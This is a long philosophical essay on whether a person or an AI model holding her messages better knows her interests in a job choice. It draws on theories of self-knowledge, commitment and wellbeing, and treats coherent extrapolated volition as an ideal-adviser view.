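One explanation is that Ruth has privileged access, a way of knowing her own mental states that nobody else has. Pain is the clearest example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) contrasts knowing that you are in pain with knowing that it rained last night. Someone might infer the rain from a wet pavement and be wrong, because street cleaners also leave pavements wet. Ruth doesn't infer her headache from anything, whereas her assistant has to infer it from her words and behaviour. Many philosophers also think that a pain cannot seem to hurt without really hurting, so Ruth couldn't be mistaken about it.

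People don't have this kind of access to everything in their minds. In the encyclopedia's example, a therapist mistakenly tells a woman called Kate that she distrusts her mother. Kate believes him, so she is now wrong about her own feelings. An assistant that drew a confident but mistaken conclusion from eight years of messages could mislead Ruth about herself in the same way.

The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker explained self-knowledge instead as part of being rational. He imagined someone "self-blind", who could learn about their own mind only as a stranger would. They would have to work out that they were in pain from noticing themselves taking aspirin. They might look out of the window and say, "It's snowing, but I don't believe it is." Shoemaker thought that no rational person could be like this, because for someone who is rational and has the concept of belief, believing that it is snowing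 includes believing that one believes it. Critics reply that real people may not be rational enough for this to describe them.

Crispin Wright discusses a related view, sometimes attributed to Wittgenstein, on which people's authority about their own minds comes from a social rule in language about whom to believe. On this view, if Ruth says "I believe it's raining" and a colleague answers "No, you don't", the colleague has misunderstood how people talk about minds. The rule could exist even if Ruth had no special way of knowing what she thinks.

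A third explanation starts from the fact that people can make up their minds. Moran (2004), in *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, distinguishes theoretical questions about oneself from deliberative ones. Ruth answers a theoretical question, such as "What was I about to do?", by discovering an intention she already had. She answers a deliberative question, such as "What am I going to do now?", by deciding. If a friend asks whether she intends to take the $140,000 job, she thinks about the job and makes up her mind, rather than searching her messages for signs of an intention. She knows what she intends because she has just decided it.

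Moran thinks that beliefs often work the same way. He builds on an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans, in which someone is asked whether they believe there will be a third world war. To answer, they consider the state of the world rather than their own mind. Philosophers call this transparency, because the person looks through the question about themselves to a question about something else.

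Moran accepts in *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear* (2004) that people have this authority only to the extent that their reasons determine what they think and feel. Someone with a phobia of flying can conclude that planes are safe and remain terrified. Moya objects in *Moran on Self-Knowledge, Agency and Responsibility* (2006) that the account also fits poorly with beliefs that people did not form by deliberating. Another objection is that deliberating may produce a new belief instead of revealing an old one. If Ruth wants to know whether she was already unhappy in the city two years ago, weighing the city's merits today won't tell her, but her old messages might.

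### Doubts about looking inward

The experiments on stockings and swapped photographs mostly concern why people chose something. Timothy Wilson later wrote that he and Nisbett had been wrong about responses that the conscious self causes, because people do have privileged access to those causes. But Schwitzgebel (2007) argues in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* that people also make gross errors about their current conscious experience, even when they reflect at length in good conditions.

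Emotion is one of Eric Schwitzgebel's examples. People who have felt joy many times may not know whether it always has the same feeling at its core, or whether emotion is entirely a matter of bodily feelings. A review of his book *Perplexities of Consciousness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the overall argument as a kind of pessimistic induction: introspection has failed in so many cases that we should expect it to fail in others.

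These are harder questions than whether one has a headache. Someone could be unable to describe the structure of joy and still know that she is enjoying a party. The questions that matter most for Ruth's decision, such as how contented she is at work, fall somewhere in between. Contentment is vaguer than a headache, but she doesn't need a theory of emotion to tell how contented she is.

Giustina and Kriegel (2017), in *Fact-Introspection, Thing-Introspection, and Inner Awareness*, reply that the sceptical argument may conflate two kinds of introspection. Roughly, one is being aware of a feeling, and the other is judging what kind of feeling it is. Ruth could be fully aware of an unpleasant feeling on Sunday evenings but misclassify it as boredom when it is dread. Evidence that people misclassify their feelings doesn't show that they are unaware of them. Such mistakes still matter for advice,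 because Ruth will tell her assistant that she feels bored.

It is also hard to say what would prove introspection wrong, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman calls the problem of calibration. A brain scan, for example, can reveal pain only because researchers have matched earlier scans with what people said they felt. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Russell Hurlburt studied inner experience together and analysed the results carefully, but still disagreed about how reliable introspection is.

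The same is true of a model that detects distress in someone's messages or voice. It might correct a careless answer, such as when Ruth says "fine" in the tone she uses when she is miserable. But it could hardly show that people's reports of pain are wrong in general, since it learned to recognise pain from those reports. People did come to trust thermometers over the sensations of warmth they first compared them with. They could do so because temperature is distinct from how warm a room feels, whereas a pain may be nothing more than how it feels.

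Maja Spener suggests assessing introspection case by case. She distinguishes deliberate attention to a present experience, passive awareness of it, and recollection. Ruth's assistant is at its greatest disadvantage when she attends to how she feels now. But a message she sent in February five years ago may be better evidence of how she felt then than her memory is.

Peter Carruthers challenges the idea that people have direct access to their beliefs and desires. He argues that people interpret themselves with the same mental system that evolved for understanding others. The system uses sensory evidence, including the words a person hears in their head, and what the person knows about the situation. Krista Lawlor gives an example of how such an interpretation might go. Katherine is standing by her son's crib when the words "have another" come into her mind. They could express a longing for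 a second child or just be an idle thought. She imagines holding a newborn, notices that this makes her happy, and concludes that she wants another child.

This account is the most favourable to an AI adviser, because a good interpreter can sometimes do better than a bad one who has more evidence. Katherine might have explained the thought away, while a friend who had watched her with other people's babies would not have. But Katherine still has evidence that the friend lacks, because only she heard the words and felt what she felt when she imagined the baby.

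Shoemaker and Moran object that the self-interpretation view leaves out a deep difference between knowing oneself and knowing others. Moran thinks that someone who has to infer her own attitudes is alienated from them. That may be true of someone who has to infer whether she believes it is raining. It is much less convincing about Katherine, who finds out what she wants by imagining it. Plenty of people do this, and there seems to be nothing wrong with them.

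### From wants to interests

Suppose the sceptics are wrong and Ruth knows her own mind extremely well. The argument that she also knows her interests best would then run as follows:

1. Ruth knows what she feels and wants better than anyone else does.
2. What is good for her depends on what she feels and wants.
3. So Ruth knows best what is good for her.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because what is good for her can also depend on other things. Suppose we could score how the higher-paid job would affect her wellbeing, compared with the other offer. The extra money adds 10 points, and each hour of sleep she loses per night subtracts 6. She expects to lose an hour and a half, but people on that rota lose two hours. Her assistant knows about the rota but slightly underestimates how much she minds losing sleep.

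| | Value of the money | Cost of each lost hour | Hours lost per night | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's estimate | 10 | 6 | 1.5 | +1 |
| The assistant's estimate | 10 | 5.5 | 2 | −1 |
| The truth | 10 | 6 | 2 | −2 |

Ruth picks the worse job even though she is exactly right about her own mind, and the assistant picks the better one despite its error about her mind. A larger error, such as assuming a loss of 4 points an hour, would have led it to pick the worse job too. So her self-knowledge still matters, but it isn't enough by itself to make her the better judge.

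The table also assumes that Ruth knows how much she will mind a lost hour. She can observe how much she minds a bad night now, but she can only forecast how much she will mind after five months of them, because she hasn't had those feelings yet. People tend to exaggerate how strongly they will feel when they make such forecasts.

Ruth can also know each of her wants without knowing how they compare. She can be certain that she wants both money and rest but not know how much rest the extra $60,000 is worth. The study of homes and films suggests that she has some advantage over an observer in knowing what drives her choices, but not in knowing which priorities would serve her best.

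None of the three explanations of first-person authority fills these gaps. Direct awareness of pain covers only how Ruth feels at the moment. Shoemaker's argument, if it works, shows that Ruth knows she believes the higher-paid job would be good for her, but not that the belief is true. On Moran's account, Ruth finds out whether she believes the job would suit her by thinking about the job, and other people may know more about the job than she does.

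The argument would work if Ruth's interests were only her present feelings and wants. But then a job she wanted on Monday could not have been a bad choice that day, however miserable it later made her, and few people would accept that.

### Evidence that no record contains

Ruth does keep one advantage, because some of the evidence exists only in her head. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought that people learn about themselves much as they learn about others, partly by "eavesdropping" on their own speech. Yet even he conceded that nobody can overhear another person's silent monologue. Ruth might have visited the office where she would work nights, felt a sudden dread in the lift, and told nobody. The assistant's eight years of messages would then contain no trace of it.

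The assistant could ask Ruth how the visit went, and if she told it, they would both have the evidence. But some of it may be hard to pass on. Léa Salje argues that some thoughts do not first come to us in words, and that trying to express them creates new thoughts that we can grasp more clearly. By the time Ruth says "I didn't like the place", she has interpreted what happened in the lift. She may have misinterpreted it, and the assistant would have only her version.

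The value of this evidence varies. Ruth's dread might be a response to something important about the office, or it might come from skipping lunch. Because she feels it, she knows something the assistant needs to know, but neither of them can tell from the feeling alone what it means.

### Predicting oneself and deciding

So far Ruth and her assistant have both been trying to find out something that is already true or will become true. Deciding whether to take the job is different. She has changed jobs four times for more money, so the assistant predicts that she will do so again. She could make the same prediction about herself, but telling the employer that she will probably take the job would not be accepting it.

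Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. If the gambler looks only at his record, he will expect to fail and may use that as an excuse for not trying. But looking only at his resolution means ignoring strong evidence that such resolutions don't last, so each way of thinking about himself can seem evasive from the point of view of the other.

Moran does not think that people should ignore forecasts about themselves. He agrees with one of his critics, Jane Heal, that a person asked to take on a burdensome task may reasonably consider a past failure to judge whether others can trust them with it. Similarly, Ruth should want to know whether the assistant expects her to leave the night job within three months. That forecast would be a fact about the option, like the salary, that she could weigh in her decision.

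People also have some power to make their statements about themselves come true. McGeer, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that someone who says "I want to go to the beach" commits to acting accordingly. If Ruth says she will get used to the hours, she may buy blackout curtains and stop going out on weeknights, which makes her more likely to adjust. An assistant could still predict more accurately than Ruth whether she will succeed.

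Ruth's decision settles what she intends to do, but usually not whether doing it is good for her. If decisions settled both, nobody could make a bad one. Her decision affects her interests only if something else happens too.

### Commitment as a source of reasons

Chang (2013) argues in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* that a person can create new reasons for herself by committing to someone. In one example, a woman's casual boyfriend, Harry, is in hospital with a full bedpan and no nurse in sight. Before she commits to him, emptying it is the nurses' job, but afterwards she may see the full bedpan as a reason to empty it herself. Chang argues that the commitment is an act of will rather than a belief about Harry, a desire or a plan. It makes his needs a reason for her, much as someone can give an invented word a meaning by stipulating one.

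Chang holds that people can create reasons like this only when their "given" reasons, the ones that don't depend on their will, have run out. This can happen when two options are what she calls "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't equally good either, so tossing a coin would be the wrong response. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, gives the example of choosing between becoming a physician, which represents helping others, and becoming a philosopher, which represents the pursuit of truth. If the careers are on a par, someone could commit to medicine by resolving to be a person who takes responsibility for other people's wellbeing, which would make medicine the better choice for them.

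Given reasons can also run out, in Chang's sense, when one option is better but not by a precise amount. A commitment can then narrow the difference but never reverse it. Chang imagines a cancer researcher who is about to develop a vaccine and whose creativity would suffer if she had an anaesthetic. If she commits to Harry, who needs a kidney, his need becomes a reason to give him one of hers, but she still has more reason to keep it.

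This means that Ruth can't make up for a mistake about sleep by committing to the higher-paid job. If short nights would make that job worse for her whatever she resolved, the assistant could be right that the lower-paid job is better. But if the jobs are on a par, the assistant is wrong, and so is Ruth if she thinks the higher-paid job is already better.

Chang's account is about reasons, and a reason to do something need not make it good for the person who does it. Giving Harry a kidney, for example, is mainly good for Harry. The account supports a claim about interests most directly when someone is choosing how to live their own life, as in choosing a career, and when succeeding at what one has committed to is part of living well. Commitments also have ordinary effects that could improve a person's life even if Chang is wrong about the will. A person who commits herself to medicine, for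 instance, will probably become better at it and make friends there.

Schaab (2019), in *Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint*, grants that the idea of creating a reason by an act of will has some initial plausibility, but argues that Chang's account alone can't make sense of it. It must be possible to fail to act on a reason, but Chang says people can end a commitment at will. It is then unclear whether a medical student who stops studying has gone against her commitment or just withdrawn it. Schaab suggests that committing means holding oneself accountable, so that the student owes it to herself to carry on. If so, a commitment could still change what she has reason to do, though not for the reason Chang gives.

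### Could a model predict the commitment too?

One reply is that a good enough model could predict Ruth's commitment too. Chang told an Oxford audience that machines can predict how people would commit, but that a prediction cannot replace the commitment itself (Cheng, 2025, *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*).

In October a pollster may know better than most voters who will win an election in November, but nobody has won until people vote. Similarly, if Ruth's two jobs are on a par and the assistant can reliably predict that she will commit to the lower-paid one, it can know that this job will turn out to be better for her. It may know this before she does, if she wrongly expects to commit to the other. But it can't know that the lower-paid job is already better, because that won't be true until she commits to it.

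This limits what the assistant can say if Ruth doesn't choose as it predicted. Suppose it recommended the lower-paid job only because it expected her to commit to it, and she commits to the higher-paid one. The mistake was in its forecast, not her decision, so it has no remaining grounds for telling her that she chose badly. If it had based the recommendation on how the hours would affect her health, it would still have grounds, because her decision would not weaken that evidence.

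The forecast could also fail because Ruth follows it. Chang distinguishes committing to an option from drifting into it, where a person chooses the option intentionally but doesn't put herself behind it. If the assistant tells Ruth that she will commit to the lower-paid job and she takes it only because of the forecast, she may never commit to it. The two jobs would then still be on a par, even though she took the one the assistant predicted.

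Her later behaviour might not reveal the difference. Villiger points out that someone who commits to tennis when tennis and soccer are on a par will choose tennis again next time, just as if they had always preferred it. A model trained on such choices could infer that tennis had been better for them all along, when they could have committed to soccer instead. It might make the same mistake about someone choosing a career.

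Goodman (2021) holds that options that are on a par set a hard limit on AI, because it cannot resolve choices between them. How much this matters depends on how common such choices are. Chang believes they make up much of life, and Villiger thinks they typically arise in important decisions, where basic values conflict. Other philosophers attribute the difficulty of these choices to ignorance or vague words. If people just don't know which option is better, an AI assistant might know.

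In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell, Chang says developers should teach models to recognise hard choices and present them to people. Villiger thinks a chatbot could also help someone commit, by prompting them to reflect or by producing text in which they find a reason they want to adopt. Accepting whatever it says would not count as committing. If Ruth's assistant wrote that the lower-paid job would leave her time to be a good sister, she would still have to decide whether she wanted her life to be about that.

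## How does the answer depend on what wellbeing is?

To judge the two jobs better than her assistant, Ruth needs to know more than her own mind, and what else she needs to know depends on what wellbeing is. If wellbeing is pleasure, she and her assistant need to forecast her moods. If it is getting what she wants, they need to know whether the $140,000 job would pay for her brother's care. Ruth can find out some of these facts more easily, and the assistant can find out others.

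Philosophers usually follow Derek Parfit's 1984 book in sorting theories of wellbeing into three groups, based on pleasure, desires and lists of goods. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* gives Parfit's definitions, then proposes a more detailed classification. *Positive Alignment* adds a fourth group, about developing human capacities, and suggests that AI developers draw on all four because the goods involved support one another. For example, someone with more self-mastery may achieve more and enjoy the achievement. But a job could make Ruth less happy and still give her more of what she wants, so she may have to decide which theory to believe.

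### Pleasure and pain

Hedonism is the theory that wellbeing consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The hedonist Jeremy Bentham held that the value of a pleasure depends on its intensity and duration. To compare the jobs, we would therefore have to estimate how pleasant each part of Ruth's day would be and how long it would last.

Suppose that sleep counts for nothing and that her average waking hour in the lower-paid job would score 4 on a scale of pleasantness. She would sleep for 7.5 hours and be awake for 16.5, so her day would total 66. In the higher-paid job she would be awake for 18 hours, so an average of 3.8 would give her a better day (68.4) and an average of 3.5 a worse one (63). The extra sleep in the lower-paid job makes her better off only if it makes her average waking hour more than 9 percent more pleasant.

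Ruth knows better than the assistant how she feels today, but this calculation needs a forecast of her ordinary mood over months or years, which people tend to get wrong. The assistant would have an advantage if it had mood ratings collected at random moments from many people who had moved to similar hours. Her old messages about night work would help less than they seem to, because people complain during a bad shift and seldom write about an uneventful afternoon. The messages could therefore make her life on nights look worse than it was.

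John Stuart Mill thought that pleasures also differ in quality, and that we should compare two pleasures by asking people who have experienced both. That would make the comparison harder for Ruth, who has done neither job, and for the assistant, which would have to rely on what other people say.

Many philosophers reject hedonism because of a thought experiment by Robert Nozick. A machine could give someone any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel, without their knowing it wasn't real. Nozick thought plugging in for life would be a big mistake. Ruth could be deceived without a machine. Suppose she takes the higher-paid job, pays for her brother's care home, and receives cheerful photographs while the staff neglect him. If she never finds out, her pleasure is unaffected, so on hedonism her life goes no worse. Anyone who thinks her life does go worse must think facts beyond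 her experiences can affect her wellbeing. An assistant that had read the home's inspection reports might then know something about her wellbeing that she did not.

### Getting what one wants

On desire theories, someone's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Fumagalli (2025) points out in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* that a preference is satisfied in this sense if the preferred thing happens, even if the person doesn't feel satisfied. Ruth's desire for her brother to be safe is unfulfilled while the staff neglect him, even if she believes he is safe.

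The simplest desire theory counts only what a person wants now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of an angry boy whose mother has forbidden him to go to a nightclub. He holds a gun to his own head and wants to pull the trigger to get back at her. Shooting himself would fulfil his strongest present desire, but it would not be good for him.

Counting desires over a whole life avoids that result but faces an objection from Parfit. In his example, a free, plentiful drug gives people no pleasure but creates a strong desire for another dose every morning. Taking it would add thousands of satisfied desires to a life without making the life any better. A desire theorist can reply that desires about one's life as a whole, such as not wanting to be an addict, should take priority.

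If Ruth's good depends on her actual desires, she has an advantage in knowing what they are and how strong. Her record of changing jobs for more money is a poor substitute for that knowledge. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses an argument by the philosopher Chris Heathwood that what matters for wellbeing is genuine attraction, not just a disposition to behave in a certain way.

The assistant's advantage would be knowing which job will get Ruth what she wants. Suppose she wants the higher salary only to pay for her brother's care, and the care costs more than she would have left after tax. The assistant would need only the tax rates and the care home's prices to show that the job won't achieve what she wants it for. If she also wants the job for its own sake, though, those figures would answer only part of the question.

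### What a better-informed person would want

People also want things because they are mistaken about what those things are like. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible, and someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tasted it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, an orphan brought up as a monk can stay in the monastery or leave to become a cook or a gardener. He stays because he has no idea what the other lives would be like, so his choice is weak evidence that staying is best for him.

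Informed-desire theories try to correct such mistakes without bringing in anyone else's values. In 1874 Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a person's good is what they would now desire if they accurately foresaw the consequences of every action open to them. Richard Brandt's 1979 version counts the desires that would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts.

A complication is that a fully informed version of a person has different needs from the person herself. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a 2013 article connecting this debate with AI, gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. She would benefit from looking up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her would already know and would not want to check. Similarly, Ruth may need an accountant, but she would not want one if she knew everything about tax law.

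Peter Railton solved this in 1986 by making the informed person an adviser. On his view, what is good for Ruth is what her fully informed self would want the actual Ruth to want, given Ruth's situation, rather than what that self would want for herself. The adviser would know, for example, that Ruth still needs an accountant. She would also reason without errors and know vividly what each life would be like. Philosophers call such views ideal-adviser theories.

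This theory is attractive to anyone who hopes that AI could know people's interests. It defines Ruth's good by the judgment of someone who knows far more than she does, so she can easily be wrong about it. But that judgment must start from her own concerns. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition behind such theories, which is that the ends by which we judge a person's life must not be completely alien to that person.

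### Why an AI might resemble the adviser

The resemblance is clearest in coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for what a superintelligent AI should aim for. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI would roughly do what people would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast, and understood themselves perfectly, to the extent that most people would then want the same things. The version for one person is close to Railton's adviser.

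A comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* explains how a system might work out what someone would choose if they were better informed. It would build a model that predicts the person's decisions and separate what they value for its own sake from what they believe. It would then replace their beliefs with its own more accurate ones and run the model again. Suppose someone reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. The original model correctly predicts that they will drink it. The corrected model keeps their desire for water, adds the fact that the glass contains bleach, and predicts that they would refuse it.

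The same method would work on Ruth's points score for the higher-paid job. If the assistant kept her weights for money and sleep and corrected only how many hours of sleep she would lose, the job would go from slightly better to worse. The result would still be Ruth's in an important sense, because both weights are hers.

That calculation took the weights as given, but a real assistant would have to infer them. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish a person's values from her mistakes. Digital twins have also tended to drift towards a typical person's answers, so a model's simulation of an informed Ruth might reflect what a typical informed person would want instead of what Ruth would want.

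On Railton's theory, the adviser's verdict is what makes something good for Ruth, so the verdict can't be wrong. Even a very accurate AI would only be estimating that verdict, and its estimate could be wrong.

### Could anyone be that well informed?

The philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati doubt that there could be such an adviser. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) calls the approach unworkable because, he argues, some lives can be judged only by someone who has lived them, and living one life can make a person unable to experience another without bias. For example, an adviser who lived as a monk and then as a gambler would still have a monk's attitudes while gambling.

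Sobel considers letting the adviser forget each life before starting the next, then restoring all the memories at the end. But remembering a life is different from living it, so someone who suddenly remembered being both a monk and a gambler might understand neither life as they had at the time. The process might also drive them mad. The adviser might become so used to perfection that an ordinary life seemed not worth living. An adviser modelled on Ruth at 35 may also disagree with one modelled on her at 70, with no obvious reason to prefer either.

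Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, explains her objection about the adviser's personality with the choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Fully appreciating either life requires being a certain sort of person. Anyone who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they had no stable personality from which to prefer one to the other.

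*Against utilitarianism*, an outline of Sobel's argument and the replies to it, dismisses the worries about madness and contempt as anthropomorphic, since an ideal judge need not have human weaknesses. Software could compare descriptions of many lives without living any of them. But if Sobel is right that some lives can be judged only by living them, this software would avoid madness but lack the information it needs to judge those lives. *Against utilitarianism* also reports a less ambitious reply by Stephen Campbell, who compares the task with ranking flavours of ice cream. People's rankings are rough, but a rough ranking can still be accurate.

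The 2013 article proposes replacing the single adviser with a kind of parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A system would simulate many versions of Ruth, starting from different times in her life and developing in different ways, and let them vote and trade. No version would have to live more than one life, and the older and younger versions would no longer have to agree. But somebody has to choose the members, and that choice could change the result. Suppose that 60 of 100 simulated Ruths vote for the lower-paid job, and that most of the 100 have never earned more than $80,000. A parliament with more members used to a high salary might vote the other way.

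A simpler reply is to require less information. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to full information, so a theory could instead consider what people would want if they knew as much as they could know. Fumagalli likewise gives up the ideal version of the theory but defends a moderate one, based on preferences people can form with accurate information and considered judgment.

This seems right for Ruth. To choose between two jobs, she needs to know about the hours, the tax, the care fees and how people cope with the rota, and one mind can hold all of that. She doesn't need to know what it would be like to be a monk. But someone has to decide how much information is enough. Fumagalli accepts that this may vary with the person and the choice, but an assistant could then affect the verdict by deciding where to stop.

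### The same facts, told differently

In a 1988 article about Brandt's definition of "good", David Velleman identified another difficulty. People's reactions to a fact depend on how they represent it, and there are many accurate ways to represent the same fact. Losing two hours of sleep a night may sound manageable, but over 240 working nights it adds up to 480 hours, or 20 full days, which sounds alarming. A film of a nurse struggling to stay awake at four in the morning might have more effect than either figure.

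If these presentations would lead Ruth to want different jobs, she has no single informed preference. We could choose the presentation that leads her to the better job, but only if we already knew which job was better. A model asked to simulate a well-informed Ruth has the same problem, because someone has to choose how to present the facts to it.

The problem is less serious when Ruth's preference stays the same however she learns the facts. An assistant could test this by giving her the figures in several forms, along with accounts from people who like the hours and people who hate them. If she wanted the lower-paid job every time, the wording would give no reason to doubt her preference. If her answer kept changing, the assistant would have little basis for claiming to know what an informed Ruth would want.

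### Would the adviser still care about the same things?

Even a perfectly informed adviser might no longer share Ruth's concerns. Norlin gives Rosati's example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser must be able to empathise with the friends to understand how much this hurts them, and may therefore want her to stop. But if the woman lacks empathy, the adviser's wish may not motivate her. Norlin compares this to a person who hates chocolate, who has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her who loves chocolate would want it.

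Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, adds that the theory doesn't specify how the adviser should choose what to want for the actual person. Suppose learning all the facts makes someone's adviser religious, although the facts don't require it. The adviser may want the actual person to convert, even though converting would be unreasonable from that person's own point of view. We might require the adviser to be benevolent, but being benevolent towards someone means wanting to promote their wellbeing, so the definition of wellbeing would be circular.

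According to Shemmer, Rosati allows that an adviser who differs from the actual person can have authority, as long as the adviser's view addresses the concerns that led the person to seek better information. Ruth wants to know about the hours because she worries about coping with them. An adviser who knew how she would cope would therefore be answering her own question, but one who had stopped caring about her brother would not.

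In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu defends the theory by counting people's ideals as part of what motivates them. Ruth may be impatient with her brother and wish she were not. An adviser who shared that ideal could recommend the job that would make her more patient, without imposing a value she doesn't hold.

These replies save something useful from the theory, but they also limit what an AI could learn from it. If Ruth understood all the facts and still found that the advice had nothing to do with what she cared about, that would be a reason to doubt that the assistant had modelled the right adviser. If she rejected the advice before she understood the facts, that would be much weaker evidence.

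Philosophers also disagree about whether something can benefit Ruth if she never comes to want it. The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that on a true desire theory, giving someone an object they would want only if they were better informed does not benefit them, because it satisfies no actual desire. Sobel's pineapple example suggests otherwise. If the encyclopedia is right, the assistant might correctly predict that an informed Ruth would want the lower-paid job, but the job would not benefit her in that respect until she actually wanted it.

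### Satisfaction with one's life

Social scientists often measure wellbeing by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives. The philosopher L. W. Sumner developed this into a theory that wellbeing is authentic happiness. This requires that a person feel good and be satisfied with their life, that they would still be satisfied if they learned more about it, and that they would keep their values if they learned where those values came from.

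Comparing the jobs would again require a forecast, this time of how satisfied Ruth would be in each. Her own ratings after a year would be good evidence about the job she took, and ratings from similar people in both jobs would help estimate how satisfied she would have been in the other.

The assistant might also know facts that would undermine Ruth's satisfaction. Suppose she is proud of a bonus that she thinks was for exceptional work, but her employer gave it to everyone. If learning this would make her dissatisfied with her life, her current satisfaction is not authentic, even if she never finds out. To establish this, the assistant would need to know both the truth about the bonus and how much it mattered to her, since the news might not bother her.

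Plant (2025), in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, argues that life satisfaction theories are the same as the desire theory that gives priority to wants about one's life as a whole, and that they are the only theories on which individuals decide what makes their lives go well. On hedonism, by contrast, pleasure is good for Ruth whether or not she thinks it matters. But even if Ruth decides the standard, she may not know which job will meet it. If she judges her life mainly by how good a sister she is, the assistant may know better than she does which job will leave her time to visit.

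### Goods that do not depend on wanting them

Some desires seem worthless however well informed they are. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass would be the best life for her. Those who don't may prefer an objective list theory, on which things such as friendship, knowledge and achievement are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

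A critic of desire theories can also appeal to Aristotle's remark that desire follows opinion. People usually want to write a great novel because they think it would be worth doing, and their reason for thinking so is not that it would satisfy a desire.

Applying an objective list requires knowing what belongs on it, how much each item counts, and how much of each a life would contain. The assistant could help a great deal with the last. It could compare Ruth's rota with her friends' free evenings, or look up the effects of short sleep on health. But she would know more about which friendships matter, and her message history might not show this. She may have sent 3,000 messages to a colleague she barely likes and 40 to her oldest friend.

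Neither Ruth nor the assistant has an obvious advantage in knowing what belongs on the list. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, philosophers can only use reflective judgment to judge what does, just as they must to assess hedonism and desire theories. The assistant may have learned from thousands of arguments about the good life that Ruth has never read, but its opinion of them also depends on its training, which is why *Positive Alignment* raises the question of who specifies the values that such systems promote. If the assistant's view survived objections that Ruth found serious, that would be good evidence for it, but neither of them could check the list against a measurement.

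Weighing the goods on the list is at least as difficult. *AI Wellbeing* notes that objective list theorists have a harder time explaining how much each good contributes than desire theorists, who can appeal to the strength of desires. Suppose the higher-paid job offers Ruth greater achievement, and the lower-paid one offers better health and more time with friends. She and the assistant could agree on the list and on every fact about the jobs, but still reach different conclusions because they weigh these goods differently.

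According to perfectionism, the items on the list are good for people because they perfect human nature, for example by developing the capacity to reason or to act courageously. On this view, the better job for Ruth is the one that would develop her abilities more. Her friends may judge her intelligence better than she does, and records of her work might give the assistant a similar advantage. But Ruth may know better than they do which abilities she has never had a chance to use.

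Hybrid theories combine an objective good with the person's response to it. On one version, friendship makes Ruth's life better only if she enjoys or wants it. This meets the resonance constraint, the requirement that anything that benefits a person be something they have a positive attitude to, or would have if informed and rational. An outsider who knew only that the lower-paid job offered more time with friends could be wrong about its value to Ruth, because she might find those friends exhausting. Ruth could also be wrong if she enjoyed the company of people who were only pretending to like her.

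The table shows where Ruth and the assistant are each likely to have an advantage, assuming that the assistant has her messages and good data about other people, but that she has not yet told it everything she knows.

| Theory | What one has to know about the jobs | Ruth's likely advantage | The assistant's likely advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | How pleasant her life would be in each | How she feels now | How people's moods change in similar jobs |
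| Actual desires | Which would give her more of what she wants | What she wants and how strongly | Whether a job will deliver it |
| Informed desires and ideal advisers | Which she would want for herself if she knew more | Her priorities, and whether the advice speaks to them | Relevant facts that she doesn't know |
| Authentic life satisfaction | Which she would be satisfied with, even if she knew the facts | The standards by which she judges her life | Forecasts, and facts that might undermine her satisfaction |
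| Objective lists and perfectionism | Which contains more of the things that are good for people | The quality of her friendships, and her unused abilities | Effects on health, time and skills |
| Hybrids | Which contains more good things that she would also welcome | Whether she would welcome them | Whether they are what they seem |

### Subjective goods and mistakes about them

The word "subjective" can mean different things, which is partly why people often mistakenly assume that subjective theories protect a person's authority over their own good and that objective theories take it away. Sobel, in *On the Subjectivity of Welfare*, considers a theory on which a person's attitudes determine what is good for them in some situations but are irrelevant in others. This theory is subjective if "subjective" means that a person's good depends at least partly on their attitudes, but objective if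 "subjective" means that nothing can benefit a person without a favourable attitude on their part.

Even on a fully subjective theory, Ruth can be mistaken about what is good for her. Sobel's 2009 article distinguishes what makes something good for a person from what helps us find out that it is. Someone's favourite flavour of ice cream depends entirely on how the flavours taste to them. But if they have just brushed their teeth, or have never tried pistachio, they may not know their favourite. A careful tester could find out by giving them water between samples and changing the order. The tester would then know their favourite before they did, though only by relying on their reactions.

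David Enoch questions whether subjectivists are entitled to make such corrections. We put a new battery in a watch because the correct time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, it could never be wrong and we would have no reason to repair it. Similarly, Enoch asks why, if Ruth's desires make things good for her, we should prefer her informed desires to the ones she has. Sobel replies that better information corrects her beliefs about what the job is like without correcting her taste in jobs, and the person who supplies it doesn't need to know in advance which job she should want.

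If Sobel is right, an assistant could know better than Ruth what is good for her without having better values than she does. It would need only a more accurate picture of the jobs and a good enough model of how she would respond to that picture.

Ruth can have more authority under an objective theory of wellbeing than people expect. Friendship may be good for everyone, but that doesn't settle which friendships would flourish in her life or how many she has room for. She may be the best judge of both questions, even though her opinion doesn't make the answers true, just as a farmer may be the best judge of a field.

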